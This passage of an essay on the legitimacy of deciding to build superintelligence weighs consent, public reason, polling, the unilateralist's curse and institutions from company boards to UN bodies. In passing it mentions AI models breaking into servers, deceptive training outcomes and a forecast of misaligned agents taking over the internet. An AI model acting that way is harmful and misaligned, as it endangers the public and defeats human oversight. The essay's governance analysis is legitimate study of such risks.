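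The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, would permit flying if airlines take proper care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. In Kumar's example, an Amish farmer called Jeb never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. Endörfer argues that Jeb deserves compensation for the lost arm, not just for the tiny risk of losing it. An AI company can take care and share its profits in advance, but it can't meet Kumar's second condition because it can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

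Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or leave the other 25 with minor permanent injuries. If the rescuer can see who would die, contractualists agree that the rescuer should save that person. If the glass is painted over, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies, and Frick's view allows the rescuer to let that person be killed. Rüger sees no reason why the paint should change what the rescuer ought to do. If he is right, a developer can't weaken people's complaints by failing to find out whom its AI would harm. This matters little for extinction, in which everyone is a victim, but it matters more for a permanent tyranny, which would treat some groups much worse than others.

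*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by people's ignorance. This could be a problem for a developer whose training method is certain to work or certain to fail, and whose 3 percent risk estimate only expresses doubt about which. If the method is going to fail, everyone has a complaint at full strength, although nobody knows it yet.

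Scanlon's test also has a more important practical consequence, because it applies to general principles. A developer can't rely on a principle that allows developers with correct estimates to go ahead, since nobody can tell beforehand which estimates are correct. It would need a principle that allows anyone who *believes* they are lowering the total risk to go ahead. Everyone has good reason to reject that principle, because the most optimistic developer would tend to decide for everyone. It is much harder to reject a principle that allows a developer to build after independent reviewers have found its estimate sound. So even a developer whose estimate is correct should submit to a check, and it should pass if the evidence is good enough to show that the estimate is correct.

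### How much risk people would accept

Häggström also thinks individual consent is the wrong standard for projects on this scale. But he argues that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood the subject. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

Voters would have to decide how much risk is worth taking, and they can't work that out from risk estimates alone. Häggström uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continuing to develop AI. Aaronson's own is 2 percent. He makes a net-risk judgement, reasoning that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and that AI might save people from them. Someone else could share all his beliefs about the risks and still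 have a Faust parameter of 0.1 percent.

Häggström doesn't reveal his own figure. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for one product. But he doesn't treat this as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, 35 releases would more likely than not end humanity.

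He concludes that the companies are acting impermissibly, but his conclusion depends heavily on his belief that the current risk is well into double digits. Aaronson could agree with him if the risk is 15 percent and disagree if it is 1 percent. The objection about consent doesn't depend on the size of the risk in the same way, though it becomes trivial when the risk is as small as the chance of starting a world war by crossing the street.

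In late September 2026, the AP-NORC research centre surveyed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent thought it was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another poll that month, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

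In the AP-NORC survey reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans therefore don't seem to share the priorities of officials who reject a slowdown because of China.

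These results count against a developer's assumption that the public would approve of its decision, but they don't show that people would reject every risk from AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Some may worry more about jobs than about extinction. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans.

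Some of the opinions may also be weakly held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. It is unclear why someone who expects extinction would care more about something else. They may feel that nobody can prevent it, or they may have barely thought about the question.

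Opinion is also dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, at 44 percent. If attitudes to AI come to reflect party loyalty, polls will be less useful for learning how people weigh the risk.

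A better survey would describe both sides of the choice. For example, it could ask whether people would accept a 3 percent chance of catastrophe from AI to halve a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from other causes, and then vary the numbers. It would also have to include people outside the United States, who make up about 96 percent of those at risk. Even a clear majority in favor wouldn't amount to consent from the people who said no.

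### Reasons that other people can assess

If people can't all consent, a developer may still owe them a justification they can judge for themselves. Public reason is the view that anyone with power over people must justify that power with reasons all of them could accept or assess, despite their different outlooks. The best-known version is in *Political Liberalism* (1993), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion, philosophy and how to live, even when all of them are reasonable. He argued that since political power belongs to all of them, they shouldn't use it on each other for reasons only some could accept.

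Rawls applied this to the most basic political questions. He argued that citizens and officials should settle them by appealing to shared political values, such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. They should rely for facts on common sense and uncontroversial scientific methods and findings.

A net-risk estimate fails this last requirement because experts disagree enormously about how large the AI risk is, how far AI would reduce other dangers, and even how to combine their estimates. Nobody disputes the arithmetic in the worked example, or that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

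Rawls's requirement may be too strict, because the science of a new danger is nearly always controversial at first. A government that followed the requirement literally might be unable to act against a new disease until the experts agreed. But people who disagree about the size of a risk can usually agree that experts disagree about it, and they can reason from that fact.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus required less than Rawls, who wanted a justification that everyone shares. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus argued that people can have different reasons for accepting a rule, as long as each person has a good enough reason to prefer it to having no rule. For example, a law requiring outside experts to inspect every new frontier model could be justified to one person because she fears extinction, to another because he wants to protect his job, and to a third because she believes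 that God made people responsible for the Earth.

This is a more promising standard for AI because it doesn't require settling the disagreement about the risks. It still faces the earlier problem of the two duellists, who agree to fight only because each expects to win. An agreement based on different values can be sound, but one that depends on contradictory predictions is likely to break down or hurt someone once the facts are known.

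A rule that lets each developer act on its own estimate would probably also fail Gaus's test. A person who puts the AI risk at 50 percent has no reason of her own to accept such a rule, and she isn't being unreasonable, since several leading experts agree with her estimate.

### Confidential evidence and personal judgement

Suppose a developer bases its risk estimate of 3 percent on test results that it keeps secret. To everyone else, the estimate is just a claim by a company with a lot of money at stake. They can't weigh the evidence or check it for mistakes, so the estimate can't give them a reason to accept the risk, even if it is correct.

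Publishing the results would change this. If publication would help rivals build dangerous systems faster, the company could instead show the results in confidence to outside experts who are free to say publicly whether the evidence supports the estimate. Most people would still not see the evidence, but they rarely check the evidence for a vaccine either. They rely on experts who could have objected and didn't. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could take on this review.

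Personal judgement is harder to disclose. Someone who has trained models for ten years may have real intuitive knowledge of how they behave, even if she can't put it into words. Outsiders can't examine that intuition, but they can examine her record, as people do with an experienced surgeon. She could publish predictions about how the next three models will misbehave and let others score them. A good score would be some reason to trust her about similar models, but a much weaker reason to trust her about superintelligence. No one can have a track record on the main question, whether AI will destroy humanity.

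After disclosure, the developer would be asking others to accept a contested public argument, and critics could point to the step they reject. Disclosure might not produce agreement, since people in the forecasting tournaments read the same evidence for months and hardly changed their minds. Secrecy may also harm the developer. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that arrangements lose legitimacy when someone bypasses public deliberation on important decisions, and that people then resist or withdraw. A company that expects to need the public's cooperation in an emergency therefore has a practical reason to avoid losing the public's trust beforehand.

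### Whether the demand is fair to developers

A developer could reply that public reason applies to governments, not companies. Rawls didn't ask churches, universities or private associations to justify everything they do in terms that all citizens share, and requiring this of every company, even a film studio, would be stifling.

But people can leave a church or ignore a film. Rawls was concerned with power that people can't escape, which in his time mostly meant the power of the state. A company that builds superintelligence imposes a risk of death on everyone, and no one can escape it by refusing to buy the product. Even if the company owes no one public reasons, the government owes its citizens public reasons for allowing the company to build AI, and it can't just repeat the company's private estimate.

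A stronger reply is that a contested estimate can't justify a ban either. Irving's estimate of 50 percent is no more a settled scientific finding than a developer's 3 percent. A ban uses the force of law against people who have hurt nobody, and public reason is supposed to restrain that.

This is right about a permanent ban that rests on a high estimate of the risk. But a government can require evidence of safety without endorsing any estimate. Drug regulators can keep a new drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Häggström wants the same rule for AI. A government could defend it by pointing out that experts disagree widely, that a mistake could be irreversible and that nobody has consented. Almost everyone accepts these facts, though some will think they don't outweigh the harm from delay. If no developer could ever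 supply the evidence, the rule would gradually become a permanent ban and would need a stronger justification.

### The problem of the default

If neither building AI nor banning it can be justified to everyone, whoever chooses the default could decide whether developers go ahead. Developers would proceed under a default of liberty and wait under a default of safety.

Gaus's theory shows that the default affects whose view of AI risk prevails. He compares each rule with having no rule, which leaves developers free to build. People who fear AI will then accept even a weak safety law over none, but people who think AI is harmless will prefer no law to a strict one, so the least worried people set the limit. If the default were instead that nobody may build, the most worried people would set the limit, and everyone else would have to accept their conditions.

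No default is neutral, but there are reasons to prefer waiting at first. One is that people can reverse a mistaken pause but not extinction. Another is that Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose by acting. A developer that builds AI imposes such a risk, whereas a citizen who objects doesn't create the pandemic that AI might have prevented, even if the objection leaves everybody somewhat less safe. Many people think this difference matters, but those who count only outcomes do not. In the worked example, they can say that the objector has lowered humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points.

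Waiting also does little good if a rival goes ahead, so the case for this default is strongest when it binds all developers. The default should also have an end date. If a pause expires after two years unless people renew it, those who want AI's benefits can end it by persuading enough people to block renewal, without having to persuade everyone. Choosing a default is still a choice about values, and it is better for people to make that choice openly than for a company to make it by starting a training run.

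### Acting without permission to save people

People sometimes have a right to act without asking. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who will otherwise die, and a neighbour may break down a door to get someone out of a fire. A developer might be in the same position if building superintelligence is like heart surgery, as Bostrom suggests. If the developer really does lower everyone's risk, it is rescuing them, and it would be cruel to let people die because they had not consented.

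But the surgeon operates without asking because the patient can't answer and there is no time to wait. The public can answer, and polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down. There also seems to be time to ask. In the worked example, each year without AI's protection lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, so spending two years asking people would lower it by 0.2 points, compared with an expected gain of about 2 points.

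A surgeon can't operate on a conscious patient who refuses. Some people desperately want an AI developer to take the risk and others refuse it, but the developer can't expose only those who are willing. People who are dying of a disease that AI might cure have a strong claim to help. But just as a doctor couldn't give a whole ward a dangerous drug because three patients had asked for it, their claim doesn't entitle the developer to impose the risk on everyone else.

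The argument from rescue is most convincing when a reckless rival is about to launch an unsafe superintelligence and only one developer can prevent it. If the launch were only weeks away, that developer might be justified in acting without asking others first. The emergency would permit only what was necessary to stop the rival, and the developer would afterwards have to explain its actions and give up any control it had gained. The mere possibility of such an emergency wouldn't justify spending years building ever more powerful models, because the developer would have time to ask others during those years.

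### Who defines existential risk

Before anyone estimates a risk, somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group had made this choice for everyone else. They said the field's most influential framework, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", mixed the study of human extinction with an ethical outlook that gives enormous weight to a technologically advanced far future that most people have never endorsed.

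The net-risk judgement depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the term includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, a world that never develops advanced AI could count as one, even if everybody in it lives well. Suppose a developer believes that without AI there is a 20 percent chance of permanent stagnation, and that AI would remove it. In the worked example, humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe without AI then falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and the break-even AI risk rises from 5.3 percent to about 24 percent. The developer could accept more than four times as much AI risk without changing its estimates of the risks from pandemics or war. A person who doesn't consider a peaceful world without superintelligence a catastrophe would have no reason to accept the extra risk.

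Cremer and Kemp recommended studying the causes of extinction separately from its ethics, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and making its policy recommendations more democratic. They also worried that people who believe they are preventing the end of the world may come to favour dangerous emergency measures.

Specialists should judge technical questions, such as whether a training method produces a deceptive model. A vote can't improve those estimates, because the answers don't depend on public opinion and most voters know less about the subject than the engineers do. But specialists have no special authority on whether stagnation is as bad as extinction, how many years of delay are worth a percentage point of safety, or whether people over fifty should bear extra risk for the sake of people under thirty. A developer's risk estimate already contains answers to these questions.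 The developer should publish them separately from its technical findings so that people who accept the science can still reject the values.

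## Which institutions could decide with legitimate authority

Even if specialists judge the science and the public judges the values, somebody still has to combine the two judgments and decide whether to accept the risk. People will disagree about that, but all of them will live with the same decision. The losing side has a reason to go along with it only if the institution that decided has legitimacy, meaning the standing to make binding decisions that people have reason to respect even when they disagree.

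### What gives an institution the right to decide

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the *sociological* sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the *normative* sense if it really has that right. So an AI company could have admirers all over the world and still have no right to decide for them.

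In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over a person, in the normative sense, if that person would act better on the reasons he already has by following the authority than by following his own judgement. Developers who want to benefit humanity already have a reason not to build a harmful system. By Raz's test, they should obey a majority vote in the earlier model, because it makes them less likely to build one. At least one of the five developers builds a system with a true value of −1 about 58 percent of the time if each trusts its own estimate, but the system goes ahead only 3 percent of the time if they all obey the vote.

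The authority doesn't have to be wiser than the people it binds. Letting the tallest actor decide reduced the error to about 16 percent, even though the tallest actor judged no better than the others. This matters for AI because regulators are unlikely to understand a new model as well as the company that trained it.

Raz allowed exceptions for experts, so a leading pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's opinion on which drugs are safe. An AI company could claim the same exemption, but the pharmacologist's case is most convincing when she is choosing a drug for herself. If five expert developers each exempt themselves from a common decision about a risk to everyone, they face the unilateralist's curse just as they would without a common decision.

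A wise dictator could pass Raz's test on many questions. Raz later limited the test to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, and it is hard to believe that risking human survival is entirely such a matter. Democratic theories therefore add that people should have a say in the decisions that govern them.

Buchanan and Keohane ask how far that demand can apply to international institutions and reject three simple answers. The consent of states isn't enough, because many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak state often has no practical choice but to agree, officials far removed from voters make many of the decisions, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

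Buchanan and Keohane set a more modest standard. A global institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, it must do more good than the available alternatives, and it must live up to its own rules and goals. Outsiders must also be able to challenge those goals and get them changed, because people still disagree about what they should be. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states, but they don't require it to be perfectly just. Keohane later adapted these standards to situations that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, which fairly describes frontier AI at the international level.

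### Who should have a say

Bostrom and colleagues discuss deciding by majority vote, but leave open who gets to vote. They describe three agents who could each carry out an initiative. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful, so it would pass if only the agents voted and fail if everyone did. They also consider a vote among people competent to judge. They don't choose between these electorates, but note that the people able to act are often the easiest to identify.

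Who should vote depends on what the vote is for. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö distinguishes two reasons for deciding things democratically. A vote can add up people's interests impartially, or it can help find the right answer, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Adding up interests means asking everyone whose interests are at stake, while finding the right answer to a technical question requires competent people who judge independently, so neither purpose favours restricting the vote to developers.

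For decisions about interests, many theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Applying the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must include everyone who might be affected by any decision the group could take, which in practice means nearly everyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

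For most decisions, such as a town's parking rules, giving the whole world a vote would be a serious problem. That problem hardly matters for superintelligence, because a decision that could kill everyone affects everyone, however "affected" is defined.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also points out that if people have a right to take part because of their interests, it isn't obvious that everyone should have an equal vote. Tännsjö thinks each person's influence should depend on their stake, perhaps measured as the difference between the best and worst outcomes for them. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would then get six times the vote of a 75-year-old with ten. But if superintelligence could extend everyone's life to about 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposed, their stakes would be almost the same. Equal votes are cruder but much harder to manipulate than weighted votes, which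 would depend on forecasts that people disagree about and could let an AI company's shareholders claim extra votes because they have fortunes at stake.

Future people are harder to include. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that people who don't exist yet can't hold their representatives to account. He also argues that political decisions don't affect people in the far future in the ordinary sense. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed without it. People who owe their existence to a decision can't complain that it made them worse off, at least if their lives are worth living. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would have been born never exist, so a vote can't have excluded them.

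Tännsjö concludes that future generations still matter, because a decision can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Present voters therefore have to answer the moral question of the future as well as they can, but nobody needs to represent future generations as an interest. A government that took this view seriously could ask a panel to report, before any vote, on what a decision would mean for later generations. Roughly 2.4 billion children already exist, so their case is different. They have the most years to lose, and hardly any of them can vote.

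### Five tests for an institution

These theories suggest five tests for any institution that might decide whether AI development goes ahead. It must be able to *bind* the people who could build the system, or the unilateralist's curse will remain. It should *represent* the people who bear the risk. It needs *expertise*, its own or borrowed. It must act *in time*, since a ruling after the training run can't help anyone act better. And people must be able to *revise* its decisions when they learn more.

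| Institution | Whom it can bind | Whom it represents | Expertise | Speed | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | One company | Mainly its owners | High, but often from its own staff | Days | Easy, even under commercial pressure |
| Agreement among developers | Companies that join | Their owners and leaders | High | Weeks to months | Easy, since members can leave |
| US government | Companies under US law | About 4% of humanity | Moderate, could hire more | Days by order, years by statute | Courts, elections, new laws |
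| US–China agreement | Most frontier developers | About a fifth of humanity, unevenly | Both countries' experts | Unknown | By negotiation or withdrawal |
| Broad treaty | States that join | Most of humanity, through governments | Could create an inspectorate | Usually years | Slow, unless planned in advance |
| UN Security Council | All UN members | Fifteen governments, five with vetoes | Borrowed | Days, if nobody vetoes | A veto can block repeal |
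| UN scientific panel | Nobody | Nobody directly | High | Months | Regular new reports |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually nobody | A cross-section of the public | Borrowed from witnesses | Months | A new assembly |
| National referendum | The country's government, if the law says so | Its voters | Voters' own | Months or more | Another vote |

### Company boards and agreements between developers

A company's board can stop a training run faster than any parliament could. But OpenAI's board failed when it tried to exercise its authority in November 2023. The directors, who had a duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company announced his return. The dispute wasn't openly about whether to build a particular system, but directors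 who can't dismiss a chief executive would probably find it hard to cancel the project that everyone's shares depend on.

An agreement among developers would reach further. Under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, there would be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

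OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next, and perplexity is:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64 and its cube root 1/4, so the perplexity would be 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

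A shared numerical limit would be harder for a company to redefine after reaching it. But a low perplexity doesn't show whether a model will obey instructions or break into a hospital's computers. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also use reinforcement learning to make their models more capable while keeping perplexity constant, and he thinks the limit would encourage this.

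Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh but understandable, since the post includes no first limit, inspector or penalty. Even with all three, an agreement among developers would bind only the companies that joined, and it couldn't represent the public. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, because they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. It later funded ten teams to experiment with ways of doing so. More than three years after the 2023 document, OpenAI's proposal still doesn't include such a mechanism.

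Karpf argues that developers shouldn't set the pace at all, even if their leaders mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing may want jobs at the company they are checking, where salaries could be several times their own. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

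Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly answers this by stating that the company can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. But the freedom to publish a warning doesn't let an evaluator stop a training run. Karpf's point about banks also supports Amodei's September request that governments require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf and Amodei disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should help write the requirement.

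Developers can reply that they know where the dangers are, and that a law written without them might regulate the wrong things. A legislature can take their evidence without giving them a vote, as it does with drug companies. It should be most suspicious of evidence that favours the company presenting it. For example, a limit on how fast anyone can develop AI may be good for safety, but it also helps whoever is ahead stay ahead.

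### National governments

Governments, unlike companies, can bind developers who disagree. In 2026 the United States mostly chose not to. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite its name, the Accord therefore covers frontier AI in general, not only AI that far exceeds human ability.

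Mascellino describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure somebody fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

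The layers would help catch a company that neglects its own safeguards. But they concern whether the controls work, and none gives anyone outside the company the power to decide that it shouldn't build the system. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. By the five tests, the Accord is an agreement among developers that a president signed.

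The same administration had used much stronger powers in June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

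This shows that a government can quickly bind a leading company, but its legitimacy in doing so is much weaker. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). People can't criticise or improve rules they can't see, and a company that doesn't know the standard can't tell whether officials are applying it equally to its rivals. Controlling a model's release also comes too late to prevent dangers during training and testing.

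State laws are nearly the opposite, with public rules but limited powers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, a negligible amount for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws give the public evidence for a later decision to stop a project, but like California's SB 53, they let the developer decide whether to proceed.

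Amodei wants federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means AI building its own more capable successors, with each generation speeding up the next. The speed limits would go further than the Accord or the state laws because they would apply before release and bind even companies that consider themselves safe. A legislature could pass them openly, courts could review them, and voters could replace the people who wrote them. To pass the test of representation, though, the law would have to specify who sets the limits. If that were left to an agency that relies on the companies' own figures, developers would regain much of the decision.

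### Why national permission recreates the curse

Even a good national law leaves other countries free to decide differently. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no relevant international laws exist, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation, because the nation with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it.

Suppose several governments each decide whether to permit a system with a true value of −1, and some company will build it wherever it is legal. The table shows the chance that at least one government permits it, if the governments' errors are independent. Each government relies on a single judge in the middle column and on a majority vote of five judges in the last column. Each judge is as reliable as a developer in the earlier model.

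| Governments able to permit it | One judge each | Panel of five each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 46.8% |

National permission still helps a great deal if it replaces many deciders with a few careful ones. Five companies deciding alone are wrong 57.8 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for two governments with good panels. But the advantage shrinks as more countries become able to host a frontier developer. With twenty such countries, the chance that at least one government approves a harmful project is nearly 50 percent.

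The table leaves out rivalry between governments. A government may permit the system against its own panel's advice if it expects another government to permit it. Companies can encourage this by threatening to move. National regulators also answer to their own citizens, so an American regulator could approve a project mainly because it would strengthen the United States, even though about 96 percent of the people at risk live elsewhere. Buchanan and Keohane's complaint that democracies neglect foreigners applies especially strongly here.

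### Whether governments would decide better

There is good reason to doubt that a government would be more careful than AI companies, though people who distrust the companies often assume it would. Trump has said he has no concerns about AI causing human extinction, while Amodei and Altman have at least described the danger and paused some of their own work. Officials may also want AI for military power, hope for AI industry jobs after leaving office, or depend on the industry for economic growth. If Karpf is right that money captures independent evaluators, it can capture regulators too.

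A careless regulator can still be useful if its only power is to block projects. If a regulator independently rejected only half of harmful projects, the chance that at least one of five companies builds one would fall from 57.8 percent to about 29 percent, because a project would need both a willing company and the regulator's approval. A regulator as reliable as the average company would lower it to about 9 percent. So even if governments are less careful than developers, it doesn't follow that developers should be free of government oversight.

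That arithmetic fails if approval makes everyone else less careful. A company might treat a licence as proof of safety and skip its own review, or the public might stop asking questions. The arithmetic also fails if the government does more than refuse permission. A state that controlled the best AI could use it to watch its citizens, rig elections or replace soldiers who would disobey unlawful orders. Unlike a company, which is at least subject to a government, a state with superintelligence might be subject to nobody. OpenAI's worry about concentrated power extends to governments, and government ownership of the only frontier project would concentrate power more than a market of five companies does.

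This is the best argument against handing AI to the state, but it applies much more to controlling AI systems than to forbidding them. A nuclear regulator can close a power station without running one. A law could likewise let an agency refuse a training run but forbid it to train models, take them over or direct their use. The agency could still abuse this power, for example by blocking a company whose leaders had criticised the president. Published reasons and quick appeals to a court would reduce that risk, but as far as the public knew, the June arrangements included neither.

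Karpf mentions a remedy that needs no new agency. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would be useful against fraud or careless security, but it can't do much about extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

### International bodies

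The most direct way to deal with the curse between states is for the states with frontier developers to decide together. If the United States and China each act on a single judgement, a harmful system goes ahead 29.2 percent of the time when either can permit it, but only 2.5 percent of the time when both have to agree. Such an agreement would cover most leading developers. By late 2026 the two governments had taken a small step towards one, with White House moves, welcomed by Amodei, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But within days of the Accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

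A hotline between the United States and China can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it can't settle whether anyone may build superintelligence. A full agreement between them would have wide effects but would represent the people affected poorly, because China's citizens can't vote their leaders out and people in India, Brazil or Nigeria would have no part in it. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the agreement might still deserve support if it did much more good than the alternatives and if other countries could join, inspect its work and press for changes.

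A broad treaty would represent more people, though unevenly. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses a theory by the philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) in which democratic states make international law by negotiating fairly with each other. Lefkowitz argues that giving equal votes to people with unequal stakes would make the resulting law illegitimate by Christiano's standards. Negotiation has the advantage of letting each state decide whether to join. That freedom is worth less with AI than in trade, because a country that stays out of the treaty still faces the risk. Equal votes are also easier to defend with AI, since every country stands to lose its whole population.

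Treaties can take decades to enter into force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several haven't. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, a treaty that took three decades would come too late. A few states could instead agree on a temporary limit and negotiate a permanent one while it is in force.

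Treaties are also difficult to revise, and making revision easy can defeat their purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could have regular reviews at which members vote to loosen or tighten the limits, so that a country that thought the limits outdated could try to change them instead of leaving.

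The Security Council can already bind every UN member state. In 2004 it required all of them to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it could in principle require them to license frontier AI. Altman told the Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But either the United States or China could veto any such measure, and the five permanent members together represent only about a quarter of humanity. The Council also has a poor record on individual rights, and Buchanan and Keohane cite its sanctions blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm people.

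Vetoes could also make a Council ban hard to lift. If the resolution had no end date, ending it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could block. One government could keep the ban in place for the whole world, perhaps because it was behind in AI and wanted time to catch up. An end date would solve this, but then one veto could block renewal. It's better to choose between these two dangers before an emergency.

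Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assign a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. Some people may make this mistake by concluding that the Council must act because only it can bind everyone. It would also be a mistake to say that Anthropic must decide for humanity because it understands the models.

The UN's newer AI bodies have expertise but can't bind governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a regular dialogue on AI among governments and others. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. A shared account of the evidence could help governments that don't trust American or Chinese experts. But the panel's work excludes military AI, and military uses are one of the main reasons states race to develop AI.

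### Direct public participation

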